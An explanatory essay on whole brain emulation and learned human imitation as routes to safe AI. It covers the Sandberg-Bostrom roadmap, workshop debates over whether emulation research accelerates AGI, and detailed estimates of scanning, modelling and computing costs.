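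Some well-known researchers are trying to build advanced AI without imitating people. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that the start-up, valued at $5 billion, wants to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs. David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, heads the company. Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, describes it as "anti-LLM" (opposed to large language models). Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has co-founded Oak Lab with a similar aim. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports that the lab wants to build agents that keep learning from their own experience rather than from people. If either company reaches transformative AI first, that will show that imitating people was a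 convenient way to start but wasn't necessary.

### Uploading with more steps

In 2025 Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of learning agents, proposed making an accurate imitation of a person the main project. He reasons that a faster copy of a person would be smarter than the original and could still share their values. He suspects that this is essentially the only way to get such an agent, and that any AI that reliably serves someone would have to contain something close to an emulation of them. On a strong version of this view, he writes, "alignment is just mind uploading with more steps". Safe general AI would then be no easier to build than a human emulation, because it would include an emulation, though unsafe general AI might still be much easier. Wyeth knows of no airtight argument for or against the view.

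Wyeth would train a neural network from scratch to predict a person's actions, using recordings of the person's brain and body as well as what the person sees and does. The brain and body recordings are meant to address Yudkowsky's point that guessing someone's private choices from outside can take more intelligence than making them. With enough brain data, the next action is nearly certain, and predicting it should be no harder than simulating the person. But the network might simply read off a decision the person has already made, so Wyeth would supply older and older recordings as training goes on, forcing the network to reproduce more of the thinking itself.

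He names keeping the outside world out of the problem as the biggest obstacle. Let $A$ be the person's next action, $F$ everything the network receives, and $W$ the rest of the world. The plan needs

$$P(A \mid F, W) = P(A \mid F)$$

which means that once the network has $F$, knowing more about the world wouldn't help it predict the person. Suppose a colleague walks in, and nothing in $F$ gives any sign of it. The network can then improve its predictions by learning when colleagues tend to walk in, and training pushes it towards a model of the world with a person in it. Training would have to take place in a very carefully constructed environment, and Wyeth isn't sure how difficult that would be. Cohen's household would probably fail the test, since its members take turns at the computer and whatever happens to them off duty never enters the record.

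One reader suggested the opposite approach, which is to let an AI learn about the whole world, including people, and then extract its model of the person. This is the natural way to use Cohen's claim that a general AI must model people anyway. But the reader expected it to be harder than plain imitation, because the builders would have to work out which parts of the AI's internal model correspond to the person. So even if every general AI contains a good model of people, its builders don't automatically have an emulation they can extract and run.

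Wyeth doesn't expect his method to keep up with ordinary AI development. He thinks it would almost certainly gain less from extra computing power than a large pretrained model with reward training, and he guesses that the disadvantage is more than a constant factor. If developers paused the more dangerous kinds of AI, emulated researchers running at high speed could work on the remaining problems. Without a pause, the emulations would have to learn to improve themselves while keeping their values, which he expects to be very hard.

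## The case that a brain can be copied before intelligence is understood

Builders of a learned imitation have to infer a person's thinking from behaviour, but someone who scans the person's brain can examine its structure directly. Sandberg and Bostrom based their 2008 roadmap on the hypothesis that engineers could emulate a brain if they had a database of its parts and connections, and the rules by which each part responds to its neighbours from moment to moment. They wouldn't need to know why a piece of cortex is organised as it is, or how the whole produces intelligence.

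One of the roadmap's examples is oscillation. Groups of neurons often fire in rhythm, and this may be how the brain combines separate features into a single concept. If so, and if the rhythm arises from the properties of neurons and their connections, a correct simulation of the neurons will produce the rhythm and everything that depends on it, even if the builders have never heard of the theory.

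### How deep the copy has to go

The hypothesis is hard to defend if every molecule matters. Sandberg and Bostrom's answer relies on scale separation, which is what physicists call it when large-scale events can be predicted without tracking the smaller-scale events beneath them. An engineer can emulate a computer bit by bit and ignore the currents in its chips, because ordinary variations in current don't change the bits. Turbulent fluids lack scale separation because small eddies keep altering the large ones.

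Nobody knows for certain which of these the brain resembles. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced sensory decisions, so very small disturbances sometimes grow into different behaviour. They accept that brain emulation is infeasible if no level of detail in the brain can be separated from the levels below it.

The roadmap distinguishes eleven possible levels of emulation, adapted from a list by the neuroscientist John Fiala. Each level from 5 to 10 tracks everything the previous level does and adds something.

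| Level | Name | What the model tracks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information and how the mind processes it, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Whole regions and the links between them |
| 3 | Analog network population | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | The firing of neurons and the changing state of synapses |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages |
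| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites |
| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and gene expression |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins fit together |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where they sit inside the cell |
| 10 | Single molecules | Positions and random behaviour of individual molecules |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

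Models lower in the table require less understanding but more computing power. Scientists understand the basic mechanics of molecules well, but a brain contains an enormous number of molecules. A level 1 model might run on modest hardware, but writing one requires the theory of thought that the builders hoped to do without.

At the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap, the consensus in an informal poll seemed to be that emulation would need levels 4 to 6 and a scan fine enough to resolve blocks of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Two participants hoped that higher-level models would be enough, and two suspected that the first emulations would need elements of levels 8 and 9. Fiala thought that capturing an individual brain would take at least level 4, and that a full copy would probably take level 6 or deeper. The workshop had little more than a dozen participants, and their answers were informed guesses.

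Building a model at levels 4 to 6 requires a good deal of knowledge about neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom also concede that builders need theories to recognise which data matter, and some understanding of higher-level phenomena to test whether a simulation is working. Their claim is therefore only that builders must understand the parts well but need much less than a full understanding of the whole.

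Researchers don't even agree on which parts of the brain an emulation must include. At a 2023 Foresight Institute workshop, Barry Bentley reported that among pairs of neurons with correlated activity in the worm *C. elegans*, only about 1 percent were joined by a synapse. He concluded that signals travelling outside synapses matter more than most people assume. Two neurons can also be correlated because a third drives both, so the figure doesn't mean that 99 percent of signalling bypasses synapses. Renaud Jolivet complained at the same workshop that earlier speakers had ignored glia, the non-neuronal cells that make up about 80 percent of cells in the cortex. Researchers have no good computational models of what glia contribute.

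### Porting a program nobody understands

Robin Hanson, an economist who wrote a book about a society of emulated people, compares brain emulation to porting software. A company that wants to run an old program on a new kind of computer can rewrite the program, which requires working out what it does. Or it can write an emulator that carries out the old computer's instructions on the new one, and run the program unchanged. If the old processor has a hundred kinds of instruction, the emulator needs about a hundred rules, whether the program has a thousand lines or ten million. In this comparison, the brain's cells are the old computer and the mind is the program.

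The comparison with emulating an old processor is a good argument that a mind's complexity needn't make it hard to copy, but it helps less in judging how hard the emulator would be to write. The processor's designers usually left a manual, while neuroscientists have to work out the brain's "instructions" by experiment. The emulator also has to include the rules by which a brain changes as it learns, whereas a processor stays the same while its programs run.

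### Plans to hurry

Two of the speakers at the 2023 workshop, which brought thirty researchers to Oxfordshire, proposed schedules for hurrying brain emulation.

Robert McIntyre, of the brain preservation company Nectome, suggested that somebody could upload a human brain within five years. He thought that transformers, the neural networks behind language models, could learn the structural "language" of the brain as they had learned human language. He estimated that, after trials on simpler brains, scanning a human brain, including every synapse, would take under a year and cost less than $100 million. He wanted every step from scan to emulation to be differentiable, so that a training algorithm could trace an error in the final result back through each step and correct it. His proposal requires less understanding of the brain than the 2008 roadmap does, because a trained model would also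 supply much of the knowledge about neurons.

David Dalrymple, then at Oxford, planned for a world in which AGI was ten years away. He rejected tiny ultrasound implants and electron microscopy with standard fat-based stains. He preferred to swell the tissue in a gel until an ordinary microscope could resolve its synapses, and to mark the synapses' receptors with fluorescent antibodies. His team would test the method on organoids, small clumps of human neurons grown in a laboratory. They would record a living organoid's activity, slice and scan the organoid, and check whether a simulation built from the scan reproduced the recording. According to *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a written discussion of the plan, he called it the first concrete plan he had seen that might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding.

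In that discussion Dalrymple explains why the scan can leave out most of what is in a brain. People react quickly, so individual neurons must respond even faster. Chemicals can diffuse only across the tiny gap at a synapse in that time, so whatever else happens must be electrical. Voltage differences in tissue exist only across membranes. The fast processes involved in thinking therefore all take place in membranes and synapses, and a scan can ignore, for example, the networks that regulate genes.

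He also thinks people often overlook that membranes contain many kinds of protein, which determine how a neuron responds to a signal, and that the neuron's shape may not reveal which ones it has. He gave these proteins about a 70 percent chance of being a serious obstacle, and glia about a 30 percent chance. His argument also covers only fast processes. Learning takes hours and depends on gene expression and making new proteins, so an emulation built from membranes and synapses alone might react like the person without learning like them.

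McIntyre's five years end in 2028, and the schedule looks hopeless. As of 2026, nobody has mapped all the connections in a mouse brain, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons thinks recent advances would allow a full mouse map in about five years for $100 million. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain, so McIntyre's proposal would require scanning about 12,000 times as fast as Schons expects for the same money.

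Dalrymple's choice of method has held up better. The swelling technique is one of the advances behind Schons's estimate, and repeated rounds of staining can now mark up to 20 proteins in a sample, though Dalrymple had guessed that at least dozens of kinds matter. But the unlimited funding hasn't come. The 2026 memo puts spending specific to brain emulation at probably the low tens of millions of dollars a year, and Zanichelli and colleagues count fewer than 500 people in the field worldwide.

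The workshop had little money. Its three winning projects received $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, with the largest sum going to a survey of ways to image brain tissue. The participants planned to publish an updated roadmap at the following year's meeting. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* began as a separate project in November 2024, and Sandberg later called it the most useful quantitative update he had seen.

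Foresight Institute has since broadened its interests. The *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024) covered brain-computer interfaces (BCI) as well as whole brain emulation (WBE). By the time of *Foresight's 2025 Neuro BCI, WBE, & AGI Workshop* (2025), the institute was giving $5 million a year in grants for neurotechnology meant to make AI safer, and running a $1 million prize for "lo-fi" emulations. A 2023 proposal shows what "lo-fi" can mean. For about $10 million, a team would record a mouse's whole life on video and audio, train a neural network to behave like the mouse, and scan the brain afterwards to check the result. This is closer to learned imitation than to the 2008 roadmap, and gives up some of the advantage of looking inside the brain.

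### Whether anyone can copy without reverse engineering

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, considers emulation without understanding totally impractical. His example is the 1972 arcade game *Pong*, which he says today's fastest computer can't run in real time if it has to simulate the individual transistors. To get a usable speed, programmers have to leave out detail, and they can only do that safely if they understand the logic of what they are simulating. Byrnes also thinks the cortex runs one large and fairly uniform learning algorithm. Anyone who understood that algorithm well enough to emulate a brain efficiently could write a version of it without copying anyone's brain.

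The example is less damaging than it looks. *Pong* had no processor and no program, only chips wired together to produce the game, so in this respect it resembles a brain more closely than Hanson's old computer does. Yet a fast home computer can run it if the simulation tracks logic gates instead of transistors. The programmer has to know how a gate works, but not the rules of *Pong*. Sandberg and Bostrom hope to find this scale separation in the brain.

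Computing power doesn't rule out a model at around level 5 either. The 2026 memo estimates that running such a model of a human brain in real time would take 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips, which is very expensive but possible with existing hardware. No one knows whether a model at that level would behave like a brain.

Byrnes's argument seems stronger for cases where a simulation disagrees with the living tissue. One participant in the discussion of Dalrymple's plan said the fault may then lie in the simulator, the scan, the biological measurement or some process that nobody thought to record. AI assistants can speed up checks of the first three, but the last is a scientific question about what the brain does. The participant worried that a team could keep adjusting parameters until a wrong model fitted the data, because biological systems are so flexible that many different models fit.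 Builders will probably need to understand at least some circuits to resolve such a mismatch correctly, though that is far less than a theory of intelligence.

### Whether brain research speeds up AI

AI developers can also use what emulation researchers learn along the way. Sandberg and Bostrom listed this among the benefits in 2008, because partial results could be useful for pattern recognition and AI. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* treats it as the main reason not to start. The paper argues that solving practically all the problems of brain emulation would be great, but that solving anywhere between 5 and 95 percent of them would be "quite bad", and that a research programme that makes progress is much more likely to end up in that range.

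Bostrom later came to a similar worry, according to Eth (2017) in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*. Brain-inspired AI, which borrows principles from the brain without copying a particular person's brain, may be the most dangerous kind. It would be messier than AI designed from scratch, and so harder to give chosen values, but it would lack the compassion and other safeguards that come with a copied person. Bostrom therefore suggested that promoting AI from scratch might be better even if brain emulation is safer, because pushing for emulation could produce brain-inspired AI first.

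People who worry about AI had disagreed about this for years. Anna Salamon's *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* reports an informal poll of workshop participants at the 2009 Singularity Summit, the vast majority of whom thought brain emulation would allow a safer entrance to AGI. In 2011, Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser, both at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), held a two-day workshop after that year's summit and reached a less encouraging conclusion. Participants put the chance of a "win" at roughly 14 percent *if AI built from scratch came first*, whether or not its makers had designed it to be friendly. Because this estimate is conditional, it isn't a forecast of the overall outcome.

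The workshop participants' collective best guess was that humanity should not accelerate technology related to brain emulation. The deciding reason was that work on emulation would, if anything, bring superintelligent machines sooner, and the group thought that having less time to prepare would lower the chance of a good outcome. In their report, Salamon and Muehlhauser acknowledged many shortcomings in how they had collected the estimates and described the advice as a guess based on the considerations evaluated so far.

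The advice is consistent with the 2009 poll. Someone can think the world would be safer if emulation came first and still not want to fund it, if the money is more likely to bring AI forward. Wei Dai pointed out that the timing argument counts equally against speeding up AI built from scratch, and Muehlhauser agreed.

The report also predicted that brain-inspired AI would arrive before emulation. One reader questioned this, arguing that having simulated neurons is no more help than having transistors in knowing how to assemble an intelligence from them. Another replied that evolution has already shaped neurons for building intelligence, and that researchers have a working example to learn from.

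Eth accepts Bostrom's warning as a general rule but thinks careful funders can avoid the problem. Brain-inspired AI needs more conceptual understanding of the brain, while emulation needs more knowledge of details, so some tools should help emulation more. He suggests nanoscale probes that measure what happens inside synapses in a living brain. He thinks emulation is unlikely without them, whereas brain-inspired AI might not need them. But he also says the probes could reveal how neural circuits work, which designers of brain-inspired AI would want to know.

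Byrnes mostly agrees that a project aimed at full emulation would do harm, but he is enthusiastic about some efforts to map connectomes. He expects a complete map to reveal little about the cortex that smaller studies haven't already found. It could help much more with the parts of the brain behind innate drives such as compassion, which he describes as a tangle of a few thousand specialised groups of neurons. At the current rate of about ten groups a year, researchers would need centuries to characterise them all. The "net harmful" post's author replied that people have often defended risky research this way, with bad results, and that funders have been unable to tell the good cases from the bad.

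Most of these arguments concern the direction of the effect and say nothing about its size. An appendix to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* attempts a number. The author, who signs as djbinder, is Coefficient Giving's Damon Binder, a biosecurity researcher at the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. (He says that the AI model Claude wrote most of the appendices.) Let $F$ be the share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience, $N$ the yearly spending on the relevant kinds of neuroscience, and $T$ the number of years until AGI. An investment $I$ in brain emulation then brings AGI forward by about

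$$F \times \frac{I}{NT} \times T = F \times \frac{I}{N}$$

years. A longer wait gives neuroscience more progress to contribute to, but makes the investment a smaller part of all neuroscience spending, and the two effects cancel. Binder sets $F$ at 3 percent. For $100 million he takes $I/N$ to be 7 percent, which gives 0.0021 years, or 0.8 days. His low and high estimates are 0.2 and 4 days. (A table in the appendix labels these as days per year of waiting, which would be right only if somebody invested the same sum every year.)

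The 3 percent figure comes mainly from history. The appendix lists 20 major innovations in deep learning. Neuroscience was a direct cause of two: the original idea of neural networks in 1958 and convolutional networks, used to process images, in 1989. Five more have a weak connection to neuroscience, and the other 13, including the transformer, have none. This is fairly strong evidence that neuroscience hasn't driven recent progress in AI, and it counts against the 2011 workshop's expectation that brain-inspired AI would come early.

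It is weaker evidence about a discovery that hasn't happened yet. Binder considers a 20 percent chance per decade that neuroscience supplies some missing insight and speeds AI up by five years. That would raise $F$ to 10 percent, a figure he calls generous. An average of 0.8 days could also reflect a small chance of a much larger speedup, since about a one in 2,400 chance of bringing AGI forward by five years gives the same average.

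The estimate is also for a $100 million investment, while the "net harmful" post is about a project that gets a substantial part of the way to a human emulation. Schons expects a first human emulation to cost at least about $10 billion. For that amount, the same formula gives about 11 weeks, but it was meant for sums that are small compared with spending on the rest of neuroscience. The formula also assumes that the money buys a typical sample of brain research, whereas a project that succeeded in emulating people would have had to find out how the brain learns.

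## What it takes to scan and run a human brain

How the brain learns is the least understood part of brain emulation. Builders also need recordings of neurons at work, a map of the connections between neurons (the connectome), a mathematical model of each neuron with the right parameters, and a computer powerful enough to run the result. Progress has been very uneven. Mapping a human brain now depends mostly on money and machines, but recording activity across a whole one may never be possible.

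### Recording neurons at work

A wiring map doesn't show how strongly each neuron drives the next, so modellers try to work that out by recording living neurons. Ideally they would record every spike, the brief electrical pulse that most neurons signal with, from every neuron in the brain. Nobody has done this in any animal. Zanichelli and colleagues count a recording as whole-brain if it covers more than 90 percent of the neurons at once, and nobody has met that standard, even with slower recordings that miss individual spikes.

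Researchers have come closest to recording the activity of a whole brain in very small animals. They have recorded about 80 percent of the larval zebrafish brain, which has around 100,000 neurons, and about half of the 300 neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. They mostly use calcium imaging, in which neurons carry a protein that glows when the cell is active and a microscope films the glow. The zebrafish films run at a few frames a second at best, but some neurons fire dozens of times a second. Proteins that respond directly to voltage are fast enough to show single spikes. Researchers have used them to film a quarter to a third of a zebrafish brain at 200 frames a second, but have shown data from only one fish.

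Researchers have filmed up to a million of the roughly 70 million neurons in a mouse brain, at two frames a second. Light scatters in tissue, so microscopes can't pick out single cells deeper than about 1.5 millimetres. These methods also require genetic engineering, which rules them out for people. Surgeons have recorded about 100 neurons at once in patients, for 10 to 20 minutes, by inserting a thin probe into the brain during an operation. Sampling all 86 billion human neurons 200 times a second would produce 17.2 trillion readings a second. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that no one will ever be able to record every neuron in a human brain.

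Many different sets of connection strengths can produce the same activity, so watching neurons isn't enough to work out the strengths. Experimenters therefore switch a neuron on or off, usually with light, and see what changes elsewhere. Randi and colleagues (2023) tested 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head this way. Signals often took routes that the wiring map didn't predict, which supports Barry Bentley's point about signals that travel outside synapses.

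Nobody will be able to do this for every neuron in a person, so the plan is to learn in small animals how a neuron's shape and proteins relate to its behaviour, and then infer the behaviour of human neurons from a dead brain. Some evidence suggests this can work. Holler and colleagues found in 2021 that the size of a synapse in mouse cortex reliably predicts its strength. In an essay for Asimov Press, Max Schons calls the approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored.

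### Mapping the connectome

Researchers have complete connectomes only for small animals. Berg and colleagues released the newest fly map in 2025. It covers the whole central nervous system of a male fruit fly, about 166,000 neurons. Earlier maps of adult flies covered either the brain or the nerve cord, roughly the fly's spinal cord, and came from different animals. With both mapped in one fly, modellers can in principle follow a signal from the eye to the leg. In mice, the largest finished scan at this resolution covers a cubic millimetre of cortex with about 120,000 neurons. The largest human sample is about the same size, less than a millionth of a human brain. Software found some 16,000 cells in it, and people had fully checked 104 of them when the researchers released the data.

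Nearly all of these maps come from electron microscopes, which image a brain slice by slice. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, a human brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres contains $1.2 \times 10^{21}$ voxels, the three-dimensional version of pixels. The fastest instruments scan with 91 electron beams and average up to 200 million voxels a second after downtime. One of them would need

$$\frac{1.2 \times 10^{21}}{2 \times 10^{8}} = 6 \times 10^{12} \text{ seconds} \approx 190{,}000 \text{ years}$$

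Damon Binder reaches the same figure by scaling up from a mouse. He writes as if someone had already scanned a whole mouse brain, but no one has. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that 20 of these microscopes would take about four years to image one, or 80 microscope-years, and a human brain is 2,400 times as big. They also cite an estimate by Jefferis and colleagues that a human brain would occupy 30,000 microscopes for a decade, or 300,000 microscope-years. The two figures agree if the microscopes average about 130 million voxels a second, which is within the normal range.

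Binder estimates that such a scan would cost on the order of $100 billion, based on the price of the machines. This may be much too low. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that running one of these microscopes costs $1,000 to $5,000 an hour. Even at $1,000 an hour, 190,000 microscope-years would cost about $1.7 trillion. A project that bought thousands of microscopes would presumably pay less, but electron microscopy still looks like a poor way to scan a human brain.

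The swelling technique that David Dalrymple chose for his plan, expansion microscopy, is more promising. Tavakoli and colleagues (2025) swelled mouse brain tissue about 16-fold in each direction and imaged 0.001 cubic millimetres of it in 6.5 hours, in enough detail to trace every neuron. At that pace a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years, which is worse than electron microscopy. But they used a standard, fairly cheap microscope. An instrument called ExA-SPIM takes in 946 million voxels a second, about 56 times as many. If it could image the same tissue in the same detail, with voxels of 9.7 by 9.7 by 25.9 nanometres, the human brain would come to

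$$\frac{4.9 \times 10^{20}}{9.46 \times 10^{8}} \approx 5.2 \times 10^{11} \text{ seconds} \approx 16{,}000 \text{ years}$$

This is about a twelfth of the time electron microscopes would take, because the instrument is nearly five times as fast and the voxels are more than twice as large. At $175,000 to $250,000 each, 16,000 microscopes would cost $3 billion to $4 billion and finish the scan in a year.

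Nobody has built this combination. ExA-SPIM currently resolves details of about 250 nanometres, which Zanichelli and colleagues call "far from sufficient" for tracing every neuron. The improvements they describe would bring that to between 50 and 150 nanometres. The 946 million figure may also be a peak rate, whereas the figure for electron microscopes allows for downtime. In the Asimov Press essay, Schons extrapolates from current prices and expects the first human connectome to cost about $100 billion and later ones to cost tens of billions.

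Expansion also lets researchers stain for particular proteins, as Dalrymple planned. Electron microscopes show shapes but very little chemistry, so they can't distinguish one kind of receptor from another. A light microscope can pick up four to six markers in one pass, so 20 proteins would take four or five passes. If each pass has to cover the whole brain in full detail, the scan would take 64,000 to 80,000 microscope-years. Tavakoli and colleagues trained a neural network to predict where certain synaptic proteins lie from the structure of the tissue alone, which may make some of this scanning unnecessary.

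Binder's appendix on the laboratory work, which Claude mostly wrote, wrongly gives the size of a one-millimetre block of tissue after expansion as 16 centimetres a side, and its volume as four litres. The right figures are 16 millimetres and four millilitres. The appendix sets aside 10 to 20 rooms for the 6,500 blocks in process at any time, but they would fill only about 27 litres. That mistake makes the project look harder than it is, but the assumption that tissue can be expanded in one-millimetre blocks may make it look easier. Laboratories typically expand slices only 50 to 70 micrometres thick. Cutting a brain that thinly would produce 14 to 20 times as many pieces as Binder's 1.2 million blocks, which he budgets 1,000 to 2,000 workers to process in a year.

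After the imaging, software traces each neuron through the images and people correct its mistakes. In the human sample, experts spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron. At that rate, a whole brain would take about 300 billion hours. PATHFINDER, an AI tool that Google released in 2025, makes correction about 84 times faster on good images. A whole brain would still take 3.6 billion hours, or two million people working for a year. Mapping a human brain therefore requires software that needs almost no checking, and Schons reports that many experts expect it soon.

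### Fitting models to neurons

With a map and some recordings, modellers can write equations for the neurons. One of the simplest is the leaky integrate-and-fire model:

$$\tau \frac{dV}{dt} = -(V - V_{\text{rest}}) + R\,I(t)$$

The input current $I$, multiplied by the membrane's resistance $R$, raises the neuron's voltage $V$, which leaks back towards its resting level over a time of about $\tau$. When $V$ reaches a threshold, the neuron spikes and $V$ resets. More detailed models add equations for the channels that let sodium and potassium through the membrane, and some divide each neuron into compartments, each with its own voltage.

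Computing power isn't what holds back models of small brains. Schons points out in the Asimov Press essay that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple neurons, several times as many as the worm has. Modellers mainly lack the numbers to put in the equations. The best models so far reproduce a few behaviours or responses each:

| Animal | What the model covers | What it reproduces | What it leaves out |
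|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (BAAIWorm) | 136 of about 300 neurons, 96 muscles, a body in fluid | Zigzag crawling towards a chemical | Other behaviours, neuropeptides, learning |
| Fruit fly | About 127,400 neurons of one brain | Responses of the feeding and antenna-grooming circuits | A body, resting activity, direct electrical links between neurons, learning |
| Larval zebrafish (simZFish) | One visual circuit and a swimming body | Holding position in moving water | Individual neurons' spikes, most of the brain |
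| Mouse | About 230,000 neurons in and around a column of visual cortex | Average firing rates and preferences for direction of movement | The rest of the brain, behaviour |

The fly model is the most impressive, because its builders adjusted so little. Shiu and colleagues (2024) took the wiring from a real fly's connectome and fitted a single number, a strength that applies to every synapse. They chose it so that firing the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second drove a motor neuron of the fly's feeding tube to about 80 percent of its maximum. With that number fixed, 91 percent of the model's 164 predictions about feeding and grooming matched experiments. (Shiu is also a co-author of the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues, which describes the result.)

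This is good evidence for Sandberg and Bostrom's view that accurate wiring and simple parts can reproduce much of a brain's behavior, at least for reflexes. But the model's neurons don't fire until somebody stimulates them, whereas a living brain is always active. The model also represents dopamine as a plain excitatory signal, although in real brains it adjusts the effects of other signals.

The worm model relied on much more fitting. Its builders checked five of the simulated neurons against electrical recordings, estimated the others from similar cells, and adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled that of real worms. A model with so many adjustable numbers can match the recordings for the wrong reasons. The mouse model had a similar problem. It reproduced firing rates well, but researchers later found that its pattern of electrical currents didn't match recordings,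 and they had to change the connection strengths and add feedback from other areas.

Other researchers train a neural network to predict brain activity without modelling the biology. Simeon and colleagues (2024) did this with recordings from 284 worms, and their networks could predict up to about 20 seconds ahead. If the trend in their results continues, predicting about two minutes ahead would take 30 times as much data, from roughly 8,400 worms. The most ambitious dataset of this kind, ZAPBench, contains two hours of recordings from over 70,000 neurons in one zebrafish. Adding training data from two other fish didn't improve predictions for this one. The same researchers have also scanned this fish's brain with an electron microscope, so modellers will eventually be able to test what a map of its wiring adds to the recordings.

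Simulated bodies can make a brain model look more complete than it is. Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025) built a virtual fly that walks, flies and makes sharp turns much as real flies do, but its controller is an ordinary artificial neural network trained partly by imitating recorded flies. Another virtual fly, NeuroMechFly, could follow a second fly when connected to a model of the fly's visual system based on its connectome. Judging any such demonstration requires knowing how much of the movement comes from the brain model and how much from a trained controller.

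### Learning the update rules

The synapses in these brain models keep the strengths their builders gave them. To see what that rules out, let $x$ stand for everything in a brain that changes quickly, such as voltages, and $w$ for the strengths of its synapses. With input $I$ and chemical signals $m$,

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = F(x, w, I), \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = U(x, w, m)$$

where $U$ stands for the update rules. In a frozen emulation $U$ is zero. Suppose the emulation meets a woman called Anna and hears her name. Neurons fire and $x$ changes, but soon afterwards the activity has died away, and $w$ is the same as it was before she came in. When she returns an hour later, the emulation has nothing by which to tell her from a stranger. It might still recognise the original person's old friends, if the scan captured the synapses that store those memories. It could probably also follow a sentence to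 its end, because some activity keeps itself going for a while and some models include the briefest changes in synapses.

Neuroscientists do have candidates for $U$. The best known, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, depends on the gap $\Delta t$ between a spike in the sending neuron and one in the receiving neuron:

$$\Delta w = \begin{cases} A_+\, e^{-\Delta t/\tau_+} & \text{if the sender fires first} \\ -A_-\, e^{-\Delta t/\tau_-} & \text{if the receiver fires first} \end{cases}$$

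The constants $A_+$ and $A_-$ set how large the changes can be, and $\tau_+$ and $\tau_-$, typically tens of milliseconds, set how close together the spikes must come. This rule fails when neurons fire in bursts or at different rates. More complicated rules fit those cases too, but nobody knows whether they hold in a brain during everyday behavior.

Finding out would require following the same synapses for days in a living brain. The microscopes that can resolve synapses throughout a brain work only on dead, sliced tissue, so each brain provides one snapshot. Rules about spikes also leave out the making of new proteins, which even a larval zebrafish needs for long-term habituation to a startling stimulus.

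Binder's worry about small errors in the update rules is based partly on medical evidence. People who have lost a lot of brain tissue can often still think and talk, while a sedative such as a benzodiazepine can interfere with forming memories without damaging the wiring.

Binder sketches two ways to find the rules. One is to grow human neurons in dishes, stimulate them in a controlled way, kill them at a chosen moment and measure their molecules. The neurons would need one to three months to mature, and each measurement would cost $30 to $100. A million measurements would cost about $100 million, which is small compared with the cost of a scan, but a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Binder doesn't settle how many measurements would be needed, and neurons in a dish may not learn as they do in a brain.

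The other way is to simulate the molecules in a synapse. Bartol and colleagues (2025) simulated one chain of reactions in a single synaptic spine, and simulating ten seconds took about ten days on one supercomputer node. Binder estimates that a simulation long and complete enough to be useful would cost between $20,000 and $2 million. But it would track every molecule at every moment, and better algorithms could make it much cheaper.

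### A generic human or a particular person

In the Asimov Press essay, Schons expects the first brain emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine many people's data to get enough. His cost and timing estimates don't cover an emulation with a particular person's memories and personality, which he considers much more speculative.

Even simple animals differ considerably. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, as many as 40 to 50 percent of synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same sex and age. Genetically identical fruit flies have stable individual habits, and some turn left more often than right for days. An emulation of a particular fly has to reproduce that fly's turning bias, while a generic one only has to turn roughly as flies do. Reproducing the bias would be a good early test of whether anyone can copy an individual.

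The first human emulation may well be a mixture, perhaps combining one donor's wiring with neuron and synapse properties measured in other people and in animals. The fly model already combines sources this way, with wiring from one female fly and electrical constants from earlier experiments on others. Such an emulation might talk and reason like a person without being much like the donor.

Binder expects working out the update rules to be mostly a one-time task, because people differ mainly in their wiring. Each further person would then need little more than another scan. But he also cites a variation in a single enzyme that measurably affects how people think. If many such differences matter, builders will also have to model each person's own proteins. They could work these out from the person's genes if molecular simulation succeeds, but otherwise they might have to repeat some of the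 experiments with genetically similar cells. They would also have to decide what to measure before they began, because scanning destroys the brain and they couldn't go back to stain for another protein.

### Running the emulation

Binder's estimate of the computing needs begins with a fairly detailed model from the 2025 report's data, in which each neuron has five compartments. A computer running it updates 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times a second, with about eight arithmetic operations each time:

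$$1.7 \times 10^{14} \times 10^{4} \times 8 \approx 1.4 \times 10^{19} \text{ operations per second}$$

The neurons account for only 2 percent of the work. An H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, can do about 67 trillion operations of this kind a second, so the arithmetic alone would take more than 200,000 H100s. But the emulation would need nine million to move the data, because reading 16 bytes for every synapse at every step means reading 27 million terabytes a second, and an H100 reads about 3 terabytes a second from its memory.

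Nearly all of this computation is unnecessary, because cortical neurons fire only a few times a second on average, so nothing happens at a given synapse in most time steps. An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, using a single calculation to work out how the synapse has changed since the previous spike. At one spike a second, this takes about 100 operations a second per synapse, compared with 80,000 for the original method. The overall saving is much smaller, because the neurons still need updating at every step and the chips have to pass spikes to each other. Binder assumes an overall reduction by a factor of about 25. He also doubles the arithmetic to allow for learning, and stores many of the numbers at half precision.

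After these changes, the limit is the chips' memory. Each synapse takes about 32 bytes, including the extra variables for learning, which comes to about 5 petabytes for the whole brain. Half precision reduces this to about 3.5 petabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing this would take about 44,000 chips. Binder deletes the weakest synapses to get below 40,000, and he prices each chip at $2 an hour.

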